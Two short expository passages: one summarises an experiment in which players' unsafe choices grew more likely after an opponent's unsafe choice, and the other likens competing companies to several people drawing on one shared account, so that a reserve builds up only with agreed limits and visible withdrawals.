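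In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After both players chose safely in a round, those further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when others would bear the harm.

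Companies in this position are more like several people who draw on one account than a household with its own savings. If one of them leaves money untouched, the others can spend it. Each still has a reason to want a reserve, but it will build up only if they agree on limits and can see one another's withdrawals.
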